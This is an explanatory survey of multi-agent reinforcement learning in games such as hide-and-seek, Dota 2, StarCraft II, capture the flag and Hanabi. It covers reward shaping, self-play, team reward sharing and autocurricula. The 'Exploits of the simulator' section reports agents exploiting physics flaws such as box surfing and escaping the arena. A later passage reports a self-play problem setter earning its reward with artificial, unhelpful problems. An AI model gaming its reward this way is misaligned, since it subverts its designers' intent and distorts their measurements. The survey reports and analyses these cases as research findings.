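# Multi-agent AI research in games: hide-and-seek, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, Hanabi and capture the flag

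## What are these five environments, and which of them are commercial games?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs, called agents, learn in a shared environment. The best action for one agent depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing as they learn. In 2018 and 2019, two laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, published results on five games of this kind: hide-and-seek, Dota 2, StarCraft II, capture the flag and Hanabi. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are commercial video games, and the agents played them on the publishers' own software. The capture-the-flag game is a modified version of another commercial video game, Quake III Arena. Hanabi is a commercial card game that researchers rewrote as code. Hide-and-seek is not a commercial game, since OpenAI built it for the experiment.

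### The games and where they come from

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five between June 2018 and April 2019 to play Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013. In the game, two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a "hero". Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connected their agents to the game engine through Valve's scripting interface for writing computer players. Their version was limited to the 17 heroes, out of 117, that the agents could handle.

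AlphaStar is DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment. Players gather resources, construct buildings and raise an army, and they win by eliminating all the opponent's buildings. DeepMind and Blizzard released a programming interface to the game, a Linux version that runs without a display, and a collection of recorded human games with their joint paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017). AlphaStar followed in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported on its games against people on Battle.net, the Blizzard online service where ordinary customers play.

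The capture-the-flag agents also came from DeepMind and are described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). Each player sees a three-dimensional world from a character's point of view and tries to take the flag from the opponents' base and carry it home. Players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The game runs on DeepMind Lab, a research platform. According to *DeepMind Lab* (2016), the platform uses ioquake3, an open-source version, maintained by enthusiasts, of the engine from Quake III Arena, a shooting game that id Software released in 1999. DeepMind added new artwork and an interface for learning agents, toned down the violence and kept the core mechanics. The maps were generated at random by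 a program, not taken from Quake.

The card game Hanabi won the Spiel des Jahres, the German game-of-the-year award, in 2013. Two to five players work together to lay out five coloured stacks of cards in order from 1 to 5. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own, and the supply of hints is limited. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), by a group mainly from DeepMind and Google Brain, introduced an open-source version called the Hanabi Learning Environment and measured how well existing learning methods played it. By default, the software keeps a record of past hints for the agent, which makes that part of the game easier than it is for people, who have to remember them.

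Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues built the hide-and-seek arena for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They used MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of moving bodies, and published the code. In the arena, one to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers, among walls, movable boxes and ramps.

### How the agents learn

All five projects trained agents by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error to collect more reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard model. At each time step *t* an agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward *r*, which is simply a number. The rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action is its policy. In these systems the policy is a neural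 network, and training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected value of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Its effect is large. The capture-the-flag agents acted 15 times a second with γ at 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away, less than seven seconds of play, counted for about 37% of its face value. The result of the match, up to 4,500 steps off, counted for practically nothing at the start. One remedy is reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate events, such as picking up a flag or gaining gold, to the reward for winning. AlphaStar's designers went the other way for the match result and applied no discount to it.

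The games are also partially observable, meaning no agent receives the full game state. Fog hides the parts of a Dota 2 or StarCraft II map where a player has no units, walls block the view in hide-and-seek and capture the flag, and Hanabi players can't see their own cards. A single observation is a poor basis for a decision, so Berner and colleagues define a policy as a function from the whole history of observations to a probability for each possible action. Their network carries a memory from step to step.

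In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against or alongside copies of itself, often including past versions. This is useful because the opponent stays about as good as the learner as the learner improves. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. Hanabi is cooperative, so self-play there means that the learning process controls every player. DeepMind used something more elaborate for capture the flag, where it trained a population of 30 different agents, and for AlphaStar, which trained against a "league" of current, past and specialised opponents.

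Self-play is often combined with parameter sharing, in which one network controls several players, each with its own inputs and memory. In OpenAI Five, five replicas of a single network controlled the five heroes, with an extra input to indicate which hero each replica controlled. Sharing makes training more efficient because every player's experience trains the same network. When Baker and colleagues tried separate networks in hide-and-seek, the agents reached the same stages of play but needed more games. However, an agent trained only through self-play with a shared network has never had a teammate whose policy differed from its own, which matters for any claim about teamwork.

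Most of these systems also have a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than the critic estimated. Since the critic is used only in training, designers can give it information that the player must not have. A centralised critic receives the whole game state, as in hide-and-seek. AlphaStar's critic came close to this, because it received the opponent's observations as well as the player's own. When AlphaStar agents were trained against a fixed set of opponents, their average win rate was 82% if the critic received the opponent's observations and 22% if it didn't. OpenAI Five and the capture-the-flag agents also had critics, but these received the same inputs as the policy.

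To measure progress, researchers turn results into ratings. The best known is Elo, which comes from chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the formula predicts

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

so that equal ratings mean an even chance and a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues extended this to teams by adding up the ratings of the members. That is convenient, but it assumes that a player contributes the same amount to every team, and it leaves no room for two players who combine unusually well or badly. Nor do Elo numbers carry over from one paper to another. The capture-the-flag scale puts one of Quake's scripted players at 1,000, while AlphaStar's internal scale puts StarCraft's built-in "Elite" computer player at 0. OpenAI rated its agents with a different system, TrueSkill.

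### Whose interests coincide

Whether agents have any reason to cooperate depends on how their payoffs are related. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, arrange games along a line. At one end are games of pure common interest, where whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. The simplest example is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same score. At the other end are games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is always another's loss. These are usually formalized as zero-sum games, in which the payoffs always add up to zero. The games in between are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, like those of a buyer and a seller.

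Hanabi is a common-payoff game, and one-on-one StarCraft II is zero-sum. Dafoe and colleagues class Dota 2, capture the flag and hide-and-seek as zero-sum games between two teams, with pure common interest inside each team. None of the five is a mixed-motive game, although the rewards used in training sometimes differed from those implied by the rules. In Dota 2, OpenAI at first rewarded each hero mostly for its own actions, then moved to full sharing of rewards within the team as training went on.

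Zero-sum and common-payoff games differ in what an equilibrium guarantees. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, as Bard and colleagues point out, the equilibria are interchangeable. A player can take its part from any of them, without knowing which one the opponent has chosen, and still have a guarantee about the worst that can happen. Common-payoff games lack that guarantee. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and each arrangement is an equilibrium, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Similarly, a Hanabi policy has no fixed value, because its score depends on its partners' policies.

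The five set-ups differ in several such respects at once:

| System | Players per side | Who shares a reward | Do teammates share a network? | What an agent observes | Human game data in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | 1–3 hiders against 1–3 seekers | The whole team | Yes | Objects and players in its line of sight, plus distance sensors | None |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | 5 against 5 | The team: partly at first, fully by the end | Yes | About 16,000 values describing what the team can see | Only to vary the items that heroes buy |
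| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 1 against 1; multi-agent only in training | Nobody | No teammates | An overview map and a list of visible units, with full detail only inside a movable camera view | 971,000 recorded games |
| Capture the flag | 2 against 2 in training | Nobody directly: each agent has its own internal reward, tuned towards team wins | No: different agents from a population of 30 | A first-person picture of 84 × 84 pixels | None |
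| Hanabi | 2–5 on one side, no opponent | Everybody | Yes | All hands except its own, and the hints so far | None |

AlphaStar fits the label "multi-agent" least well. The 2017 StarCraft paper described the game as multi-agent on two levels, because players compete and because each player's hundreds of units must work together. In AlphaStar, however, one policy controls all of a player's units. The many other agents served as opponents during training, and only one agent plays in a match against a person.

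As for the last column, an agent can learn without human games and still depend on human knowledge. The OpenAI team used its knowledge of Dota 2 to write the list of shaped rewards, and hand-written rules, not the network, determined which items the heroes bought.

### Why laboratories chose games

In 2017, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues listed the advantages of using games for AI research. Games have an objective measure of success. They run with the same rules on any machine, so laboratories can compare results, and because they are simulations, researchers can control them precisely and run them in bulk. Many games also have keen human players, some of them extremely skilled, whose performance can be compared with an AI's. And because somebody else designed the game to be hard for people, researchers can't tailor the problem to their algorithm.

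Agents trained with these methods learn slowly, so they need to play many games. A capture-the-flag agent trained on about 450,000 five-minute games, which would take a person more than four years of nonstop play. Software makes this feasible, though it can still take a lot of computing power. DeepMind ran 16,000 StarCraft II matches at a time for each agent in training, while a turn of Hanabi takes about a tenth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor. DeepMind Lab also pauses the game until the agent has chosen its action, so a slow network does not fall behind.

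The other advantages apply unevenly. Dota 2 and StarCraft II have professionals, and people who know nothing about machine learning can appreciate a win against them. Hanabi has experienced players, but Bard and colleagues found them hard to use as a benchmark because people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, and people at a table can pick up cues from a partner's eyes. Bard and colleagues compared their agents with hand-written programs instead. Hide-and-seek has no champions, and OpenAI both set the rules and trained the agents, so its evidence had to come from the strategies that appeared and from separate tests of skill.

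*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes further advantages of games of pure conflict: they are easy to score by whether the agent beat its opponent, opponents of rising skill provide a natural course of training, and the mathematics is simpler than with mixed motives. Citations reflect the preference for such games. When Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers on multi-agent problems by type of game, 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Yet pure conflict is rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two options and rank the outcomes, the great majority contain some common interest.

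Agents cannot learn cooperation in two-player zero-sum games, but they can in the three team games and Hanabi, though only with players who win and lose together. Trust and keeping commitments become problems when a partner could gain by breaking an agreement, and the rules of these five games never give a teammate that incentive.

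## How did a simple hide-and-seek reward lead to six rounds of strategy?

In hide-and-seek, an agent's reward depends on whether the seekers can see a hider. The agents got no reward for touching boxes, but over several hundred million games the hiders learned to build forts and the seekers learned to get into them. Baker and colleagues attribute this to competition, in which each team's successful strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. A sequence of ever harder tasks that learning agents create for one another is called an autocurriculum.

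### The arena and the reward

A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96 steps (40%), so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena. A program varies the number of players and boxes, their positions and the walls from game to game. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

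No one earns anything in the preparation phase. At each of the remaining 144 steps,

hider's reward = +1 if no seeker sees any hider, −1 if a seeker sees at least one,

and a seeker's reward is the same number with the sign reversed. A hider's total for the game therefore lies between −144 and +144. Because the whole team shares the score, a hider behind a wall still loses a point when a seeker spots its teammate. The only other term is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

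### The six stages

The agents began by moving at random. In the first stage, the seekers soon learned to chase and the hiders to run. Once the seekers chased well, running seldom kept a whole team out of sight. A box that happened to stand between a hider and a seeker now affected the reward, and training made the actions that had put it there more likely. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts. They pushed boxes together or against walls, locked them and stayed inside.

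Chasing was useless against a locked fort. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the fort and climb over the wall. The hiders took only about 10 million more games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and lock them there.

Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end with this ramp defence. But at about 380 million games, the seekers began "box surfing". They took a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode the box across the arena to the fort. In the sixth and last stage, surf defence, the hiders locked all the boxes and ramps before the seekers could move, leaving them nothing to use.

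The stages are very unevenly spaced, probably because some strategies need many more steps to go right before the reward changes. The hiders learned ramp defence quickly because they already knew how to drag and lock things. A surfing seeker has to bring a box to the right place, climb onto it, hold on to it and steer, and it gains nothing until it can see over the fort's wall.

The reward curve doesn't reliably show when a new stage begins. OpenAI noted in its account of the experiment that reward in a competitive game doesn't show whether both teams are improving evenly or both have stagnated. Baker and colleagues therefore relied on what they saw in the games and on statistics such as how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked. They also devised five tests of whether the skills carry over to other tasks.

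### Did the hiders divide the work?

The shared score gives hiders a reason to protect one another, and Baker and colleagues report that the hiders worked as a team. They fetched separate boxes for a shared fort, which saves time in a short preparation phase. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

This is weaker evidence for a division of labour than it looks, because two hiders who ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. For every 100 boxes a lone hider locks, hiders in a pair average about 63 each over the same number of games, and hiders in a trio about 45. The hiders may be sharing a job of fixed size, since a fort needs only so many boxes. But they might also be getting in each other's way, or one might lock most of the boxes while the others hide. The totals fit all three explanations. A more direct test would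 be to block a hider's view of its teammate, or make the teammate go for a different box, and see whether the hider's choice changes.

Training also went through all six stages in games of one hider against one seeker, so the strategies did not depend on having a team. The team games show that several agents, each acting on its own observations and memory, can build one fort without spoiling each other's work. This coordination is modest, and the teammates were copies of the same network, which raises the question of whether they count as separate agents.

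### What the result depended on

The simple reward led to these strategies only under the right conditions, one of which was large-scale training. The network adjusts its policy after each batch of experience, which Baker and colleagues measured in chunks of ten time steps. With their standard batch of 64,000 chunks, training took about 132 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 did not reach it within the number of games allowed. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches greatly reduced the hours needed but had little effect on the number of games. A plausible reason the smaller batches failed is that successes with a new strategy are rare at first, so a small batch contains too few of them to distinguish from chance.

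A later team met the same obstacle when they set out to reproduce the hide-and-seek results. None of the existing training systems they tried could handle the necessary batches of 320,000 time steps. *SRL* (2023) describes the system they built, which is designed for training on thousands of processor cores. Its developers included Yi Wu, who co-wrote the hide-and-seek study. Using this system and the original settings, they reproduced the first four stages up to five times faster than OpenAI had. When they doubled the size of the play area, training with the same computing resources took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence. The early stages therefore don't depend on OpenAI's software, but the reproduction did not extend to box surfing.

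Variety in the layouts mattered too. When Baker and colleagues made the games more alike, fewer of the stages appeared. If the boxes and walls were always in the same places, a hider could succeed by memorising a route, but random layouts reward a way of building that works almost anywhere. The centralised critic also mattered, because training never got past ramp use when the critic was limited to what the player could see.

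The locking rule also shaped the strategies, because seekers can't unlock what the hiders have locked. If seekers could unlock the boxes, they could pull a fort apart without needing ramps, and if nobody could lock anything, they could push the boxes aside. Under the actual rule, seekers can get into a fort only by going over the top, and the designers supplied two ramps for that. The agents discovered the strategies themselves, but the arena's rules and objects made each one possible and worthwhile.

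### Competition compared with curiosity

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), the DeepMind essay that introduced the word "autocurriculum", describes the process as "exploration by exploitation". A reinforcement learner normally has to balance repeating what has worked so far against trying something new. When its opponent adapts, the learner can keep pursuing whatever earns the most reward and will still end up in new situations, because what earns the most reward keeps changing.

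The main alternative is intrinsic motivation, which means rewarding an agent for exploring. OpenAI tried a form called count-based exploration in the hide-and-seek arena, which counts how often the agent has visited each state and gives it more reward for reaching states it has seldom visited. The effect depends heavily on what the designer includes in a "state". In one version, the state was only the positions of the boxes, so the agent could earn reward only by moving boxes to new places. In another, the state was all the information a hide-and-seek agent receives.

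OpenAI reported that the curious agents moved objects around "in a seemingly undirected fashion", while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. The curious agents did less with the objects as the state included more detail. This is to be expected, since an agent rewarded for any new combination of positions, angles and speeds can earn rewards by wandering about. OpenAI concluded that competition would be the better way to produce skills relevant to people as environments grow more complex.

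The comparison shows that competition steers exploration towards objects that matter in the contest. It is less convincing as a measure of skill, because OpenAI judged the behaviour by how easily a person could interpret it. People recognise a fort in hide-and-seek because they know the game. A curious agent has nobody to hide from, and a fort would bring it no more reward than any other new arrangement of boxes.

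### Exploits of the simulator

Box surfing is impossible in the real world. A person standing on a crate cannot drag it along by pulling at it, because their feet push back on the crate as hard as their hands pull. In the simulation, the move action applies an outside force to the agent, even when it isn't touching the floor. Grabbing ties the agent to the object, so a seeker that stands on a box, grabs it and moves forward takes the box along. The flaw is in how OpenAI defined the agents' movement. MuJoCo, the physics simulator, correctly calculated the effects of a force that should not have been there, although *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls this a bug in the simulator.

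The agents found other flaws. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that early versions of the arena had no boundary, so hiders could escape by running away forever. Some took a box with them. The penalty for leaving the play area stopped this. OpenAI also saw hiders use errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launch themselves into the air by running at a ramp against a wall at the right angle.

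Reinforcement learning cannot tell a flaw from an intended feature, because agents are trained only on reward, which is the same for both. People have to make the distinction. OpenAI removed endless running as a fault but kept box surfing, and counted it and the defence against it as two of the six stages. If the designers had let agents move themselves only when standing on the floor, the sequence might well have ended with ramp defence, as they had expected. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted chasing, hiding and forts, but not surfing. The surprise is good evidence that competition drives agents to search an environment thoroughly, but poor evidence that they learn how tools work outside it.

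### Can an autocurriculum go on producing new skills?

Researchers hoped that competition could replace the human labour of inventing tasks. An agent stops learning once it has mastered its environment, so somebody has to build another one. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem" and illustrate it with a solitaire version of Go, in which a single player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is a line of stones around the edge, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

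Leibo and colleagues asked whether autocurricula will generate enough diversity and answered, "Perhaps not." Even with an opponent, learners in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy loses to another, can cycle through the strategies forever without improving. In a game with few strategies, learners can be expected to settle into an equilibrium. The researchers also expected new challenges to come from inside groups, where members are tempted to live off the efforts of others. Hide-and-seek lacks that source because teammates share a single score.

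OpenAI wrote that agents adapting to each other "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". Yet Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the space of strategies in their own game is bounded and that agents would probably not get beyond the six stages. The two statements are compatible. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) states that innovation could in theory grow without bound, limited only by the strategies that the environment allows and the agents' capacity to learn. In hide-and-seek, the environment set the limit, because the seekers have no further move to discover once the hiders have locked every box and ramp.

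A recent experiment with a different kind of agent supports this reading. *AgentGarten* (2026) put a pretrained model into a one-on-one version of the game, where it saw only rendered images and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, it wrote down lessons for the next. Hiders were building shelters by the fourth round (about 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by the tenth (about 50 games). Comparing these numbers with the 25 million and 100 million games in OpenAI's experiment doesn't show which agents learned faster, as the researchers point out, because the model already knew what ramps and walls are for. It may also have read about OpenAI's experiment. Still, shelters again came before ramps, which suggests that the order depends largely on the arena.

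In richer settings, competition has kept agents adapting, though often within a narrowing range. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) trained attackers against defenders and found that when one side stopped learning, the other's progress soon stalled. While both sides kept learning, they kept cycling through strategies and counter-strategies. The researchers consider this cycle useful because it keeps old skills in practice, but it is also the kind of repetition that Leibo and colleagues warned about.

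Training against past opponents as well as the current one is a known remedy for cycling. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, measured its effect in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A language model wrote and modified the programs, and in each round it had to produce one that beat its predecessors. Training against up to ten earlier winners instead of only the last one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. Over the rounds, the programs also beat or tied with a growing number of human-written opponents they had not trained against. However, 96 runs from different starting points drifted towards similar behaviour, and within each run the behaviour changed more and more slowly. Part of the slowdown comes from the training method, because one new opponent makes less difference when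 there are already nine. The similarity between runs is more informative, because it shows that competition made the programs less varied as it made them better all-rounders.

Language models can also create tasks for themselves. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets mathematics problems and another tries to solve them. *R-Diverse* (2026) ran this method for five rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters, and the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. A version designed to keep the problems varied improved in every round and reached 52.6. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that the variety of the problems stagnates early, and that the usual measures of diversity, which compare wording, fail to detect this. Model size seems to matter too. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which used self-play to train models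 to use software tools, smaller models typically peaked around the third round, while a larger one was still improving after five.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for 200 rounds instead of five, using mathematical theorems whose proofs a computer can check. They trace the usual plateau to something much like the exploits in hide-and-seek. One copy of the model set problems for another and earned reward when the solver found them hard but not impossible. It learned to get that reward with long, artificial statements that taught the solver little. By the end, more than 80% of its problems required a proof that at least one of a set of statements was true. Bailey and colleagues then added a third copy to score each problem for clarity and for relevance to the theorems still unsolved. With this addition, a model of 7 billion parameters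 kept improving until it had solved more of some 3,300 theorems than a model of 671 billion parameters could in four attempts at each. The curve fitted to its progress still levels off, at a point 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Like the guide, other recent methods add a judge from outside the contest. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, argue that ordinary self-play gets stuck because it rewards only winning. For a pursuit game, they used a language model to write strategies as code and to check that each was new before adding it to a collection. The best of these beat strong strategies designed by people. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, used a model to review recordings of small StarCraft battles and choose the next training task. In one case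 the agents were losing every battle, but the model kept them on the same task, and their win rate rose to about 80%. Results like these support autocurricula with a judge of what is worth learning, which falls short of the original hope that competition alone would be enough.

Counting the stages can also overstate what the agents learned. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a curriculum that only produces harder games from one that adds skills the agent can reuse and combine, and warns that self-play may accumulate tricks specific to one task. By that standard, the agents learned fewer than six skills across the six stages of hide-and-seek, because ramp defence and surf defence apply the dragging and locking that the hiders had learned for their forts to more objects.

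## How did five copies of one network learn to play Dota 2 as a team?

A Dota 2 team must cooperate for about 45 minutes before it wins or loses, whereas hiders in hide-and-seek lose a point as soon as a seeker sees one of them. Much of the Dota 2 map is also hidden from the team. OpenAI Five learned to play under these conditions using five copies of one network. Each copy received nearly the same information, and the reward shifted from the individual hero to the whole team as training went on.

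### What the game demands

The two bases lie in opposite corners of a square map, and three paths called lanes connect them. Small computer-controlled fighters called creeps move steadily from each base towards the other. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger.

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per hero in a 45-minute game. Berner and colleagues put a game of chess at 80 moves and a game of Go at 150. A Dota 2 hero also has thousands of possible actions at each step, because most commands need a target.

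Many decisions in Dota 2 require choosing between a quick gain and a later one. OpenAI (2018) noted that heroes who group up to attack a tower give up gold they could have collected in that time. The benefit may come only minutes later, and the attack may fail if some of the five heroes don't join.

Fog hides parts of the map, so a team has to infer where its opponents are. Teammates share their vision, so they don't need to tell each other what they have seen, but they still have to settle on a plan. The fog applied to OpenAI Five's agents too, although The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) reported that they could see the whole map. The agents did receive everything visible at once, while a person has to click around to find it.

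### One network, five heroes

At each step, each hero's copy of the network takes in about 16,000 values, such as the position and health of each visible unit, and condenses them into one list of numbers. It then adds a marker for the hero it controls. The list goes into a recurrent layer, which also receives its own output from the previous step and so works as a memory. This layer holds 84% of the network's 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network uses the layer's output to estimate future reward and to calculate a probability for each available action, then picks an action at random according to those probabilities.

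Apart from the marker, the five copies' inputs differ only in a few details, such as each hero's distance from other units, the terrain around that hero and its last action. The marker lets one copy play a healer while another plays a fighter.

In 2018, OpenAI wrote that the system had no explicit communication channel between the heroes' networks, but the final network did have a narrow link. For each number in a quarter of the processed list, it took the highest value among the five copies and passed it to all of them, so that each copy could use details that only a teammate had received. Since these details included a hero's last action, information about that action could in principle reach its teammates at the next step, about an eighth of a second later. Berner and colleagues did not test whether the differing inputs mattered and thought the agents might not need them.

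Even without messages, the five copies are likely to agree because they use the same parameters and almost the same input numbers. If an enemy hero strays too far from its team and one copy's output favors attacking, the other copies' outputs probably will too. Five people would need to talk or have practiced together for a long time to agree like this.

Some of the teamwork came from hand-written rules. A team needs shared items, such as wards, which keep part of the map in view, and in human teams the heroes with the least wealth usually buy them. OpenAI trained a small extra network to predict which heroes would end the game poorest, and a script used the prediction to decide who bought the shared items. A separate program, not the policy, chose the team's heroes before a match. The policy had trained on random line-ups, and the program compared the predicted chances of winning for all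 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams. At each turn in the selection, it picked the hero that left the best result if the opponents also chose well.

### Learning from present and past opponents

OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself to guard against "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle anyone else. To choose among them, OpenAI gave each old version *i* a score *q*ᵢ and selected it with a probability *p*ᵢ proportional to e^*q*ᵢ. If the current team beat that version, its score fell by

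0.01 / (N*p*ᵢ),

where N is the number of old versions. If the old version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by *p*ᵢ makes up for the fact that the program selects some versions more often than others. On average, therefore, a score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the version loses, and the ones that can still win remain in use.

The training method, proximal policy optimization, limited how far one update could change the policy. Games were too long to process whole, so the machines sent them in 34-second pieces. For each piece, the critic's estimate replaced the rewards from the rest of the game.

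Berner and colleagues express the discount factor γ as a time horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. Over the whole training run they lengthened the horizon from one minute to 14. In a separate experiment, they took an agent trained with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate improved with horizons of up to 6–12 minutes. This matters for teamwork, because a group attack costs gold at once and may bring its main reward several minutes later.

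According to OpenAI, the heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games. Within hours they were collecting gold, and after several days they were moving around the map to help one another in the lanes. At one stage, all five stayed in a single lane and fought whoever came, which brought quick rewards but left the resources of the other two lanes to the enemy. To prevent this, OpenAI assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalised them for leaving. A later test showed little benefit from this rule, so the agents might have learned to spread out without it.

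### From individual reward to team reward

A reward that comes once in 20,000 decisions gives little guidance, so OpenAI added shaped rewards to the one for winning. Some go to the hero responsible and others to every hero on the team:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
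| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |

Destroying a barracks earned a larger reward than winning the game only at the start of a match. Heroes grow so powerful that rewards from late events would otherwise dominate the total, so OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, a barracks earned only about 1.3.

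OpenAI also subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. As a result, one team's gain was always the other's loss, and two teams that collected equal amounts of gold got nothing for it. Otherwise, both teams could have scored well by collecting gold without fighting, and agents in self-play might have settled into doing so.

The last adjustment, "team spirit", determines how much teammates share. If hero *i* has earned ρᵢ and the team average is ρ̄, the hero's final reward is

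*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where the team spirit τ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so that the average is 2. With τ = 0.2, the earner receives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and each teammate receives 0.4. With τ = 1, all five receive 2. The total is 10 in both cases, because team spirit only redistributes reward.

For any τ, the hero that earns a reward keeps a share of 1 − 0.8τ, and each teammate gets 0.2τ. A hero therefore gets more reward by leaving gold to a teammate only if the teammate would gain more than (1 − 0.8τ) / (0.2τ) times as much from it. This factor is about 12.7 at τ = 0.3, where OpenAI Five began, and 2.25 at 0.8. At 1, any net gain to the team is enough. Even at τ = 0 the heroes would share some interests, since they would all still receive the rewards for towers, barracks and winning.

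Although the aim was selfless play, training did not start with τ = 1, because sharing rewards makes it harder to work out whose action earned them. Suppose a hero finds a slightly better way to kill creeps, while the rewards of all five heroes vary at random, independently and to the same degree. With τ = 0, that hero's reward reflects the full improvement, along with the random variation of one hero's reward. With τ = 1, each hero receives the team average, in which the improvement shrinks to a fifth but the random variation shrinks only to 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single hero's. Detecting the improvement then takes about five times as many games. Real teammates' rewards are not independent, so the factor of five is only illustrative, but the example shows why beginners learn to fight and collect gold faster when each is rewarded for its own actions.

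Sharing rewards can also lead agents to neglect their own tasks. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that when all agents in a group have the same mixture of own and shared reward, some often stop learning the individual task and work only for the shared reward, whoever else is in the group. OpenAI Five also used one mixture for all its heroes, but a single network had to play every hero in random line-ups, which made it harder for one copy to settle into working only for the shared reward.

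OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In the version it described in June 2018, τ had started at 0. Berner and colleagues compared fixed values only in early training. Agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at first, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. At TrueSkill ratings of 150 to 175, the best value was 0.5. The version that beat the world champions was rated 254, and a lead of just 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games, so the comparison ended far below professional level. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best later on because it rewards what they actually wanted, but they did not extend the comparison to check.

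Other evidence suggests that complete sharing is not essential. After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, and raised τ only from 0.3 to 0.8. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so agents can reach this level while keeping part of their own rewards. The result doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1, because Rerun had the advantage of training on the finished version of the game throughout.

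Rerun's agents played worse once they began to use Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. The lower τ may have been the cause, since the original agents met the item only after τ had reached 1 and had no such trouble. Berner and colleagues suspect that an item that changes hands makes individual rewards more variable and so harder to predict, but they did not test this.

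*Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) describes almost the same blend, using the group's total instead of its average, as a way to train agents whose interests only partly agree. It also notes that such a blend cannot find some of the compromises in which no agent could gain without another losing. This matters less in Dota 2, where only the team's result counts in the end.

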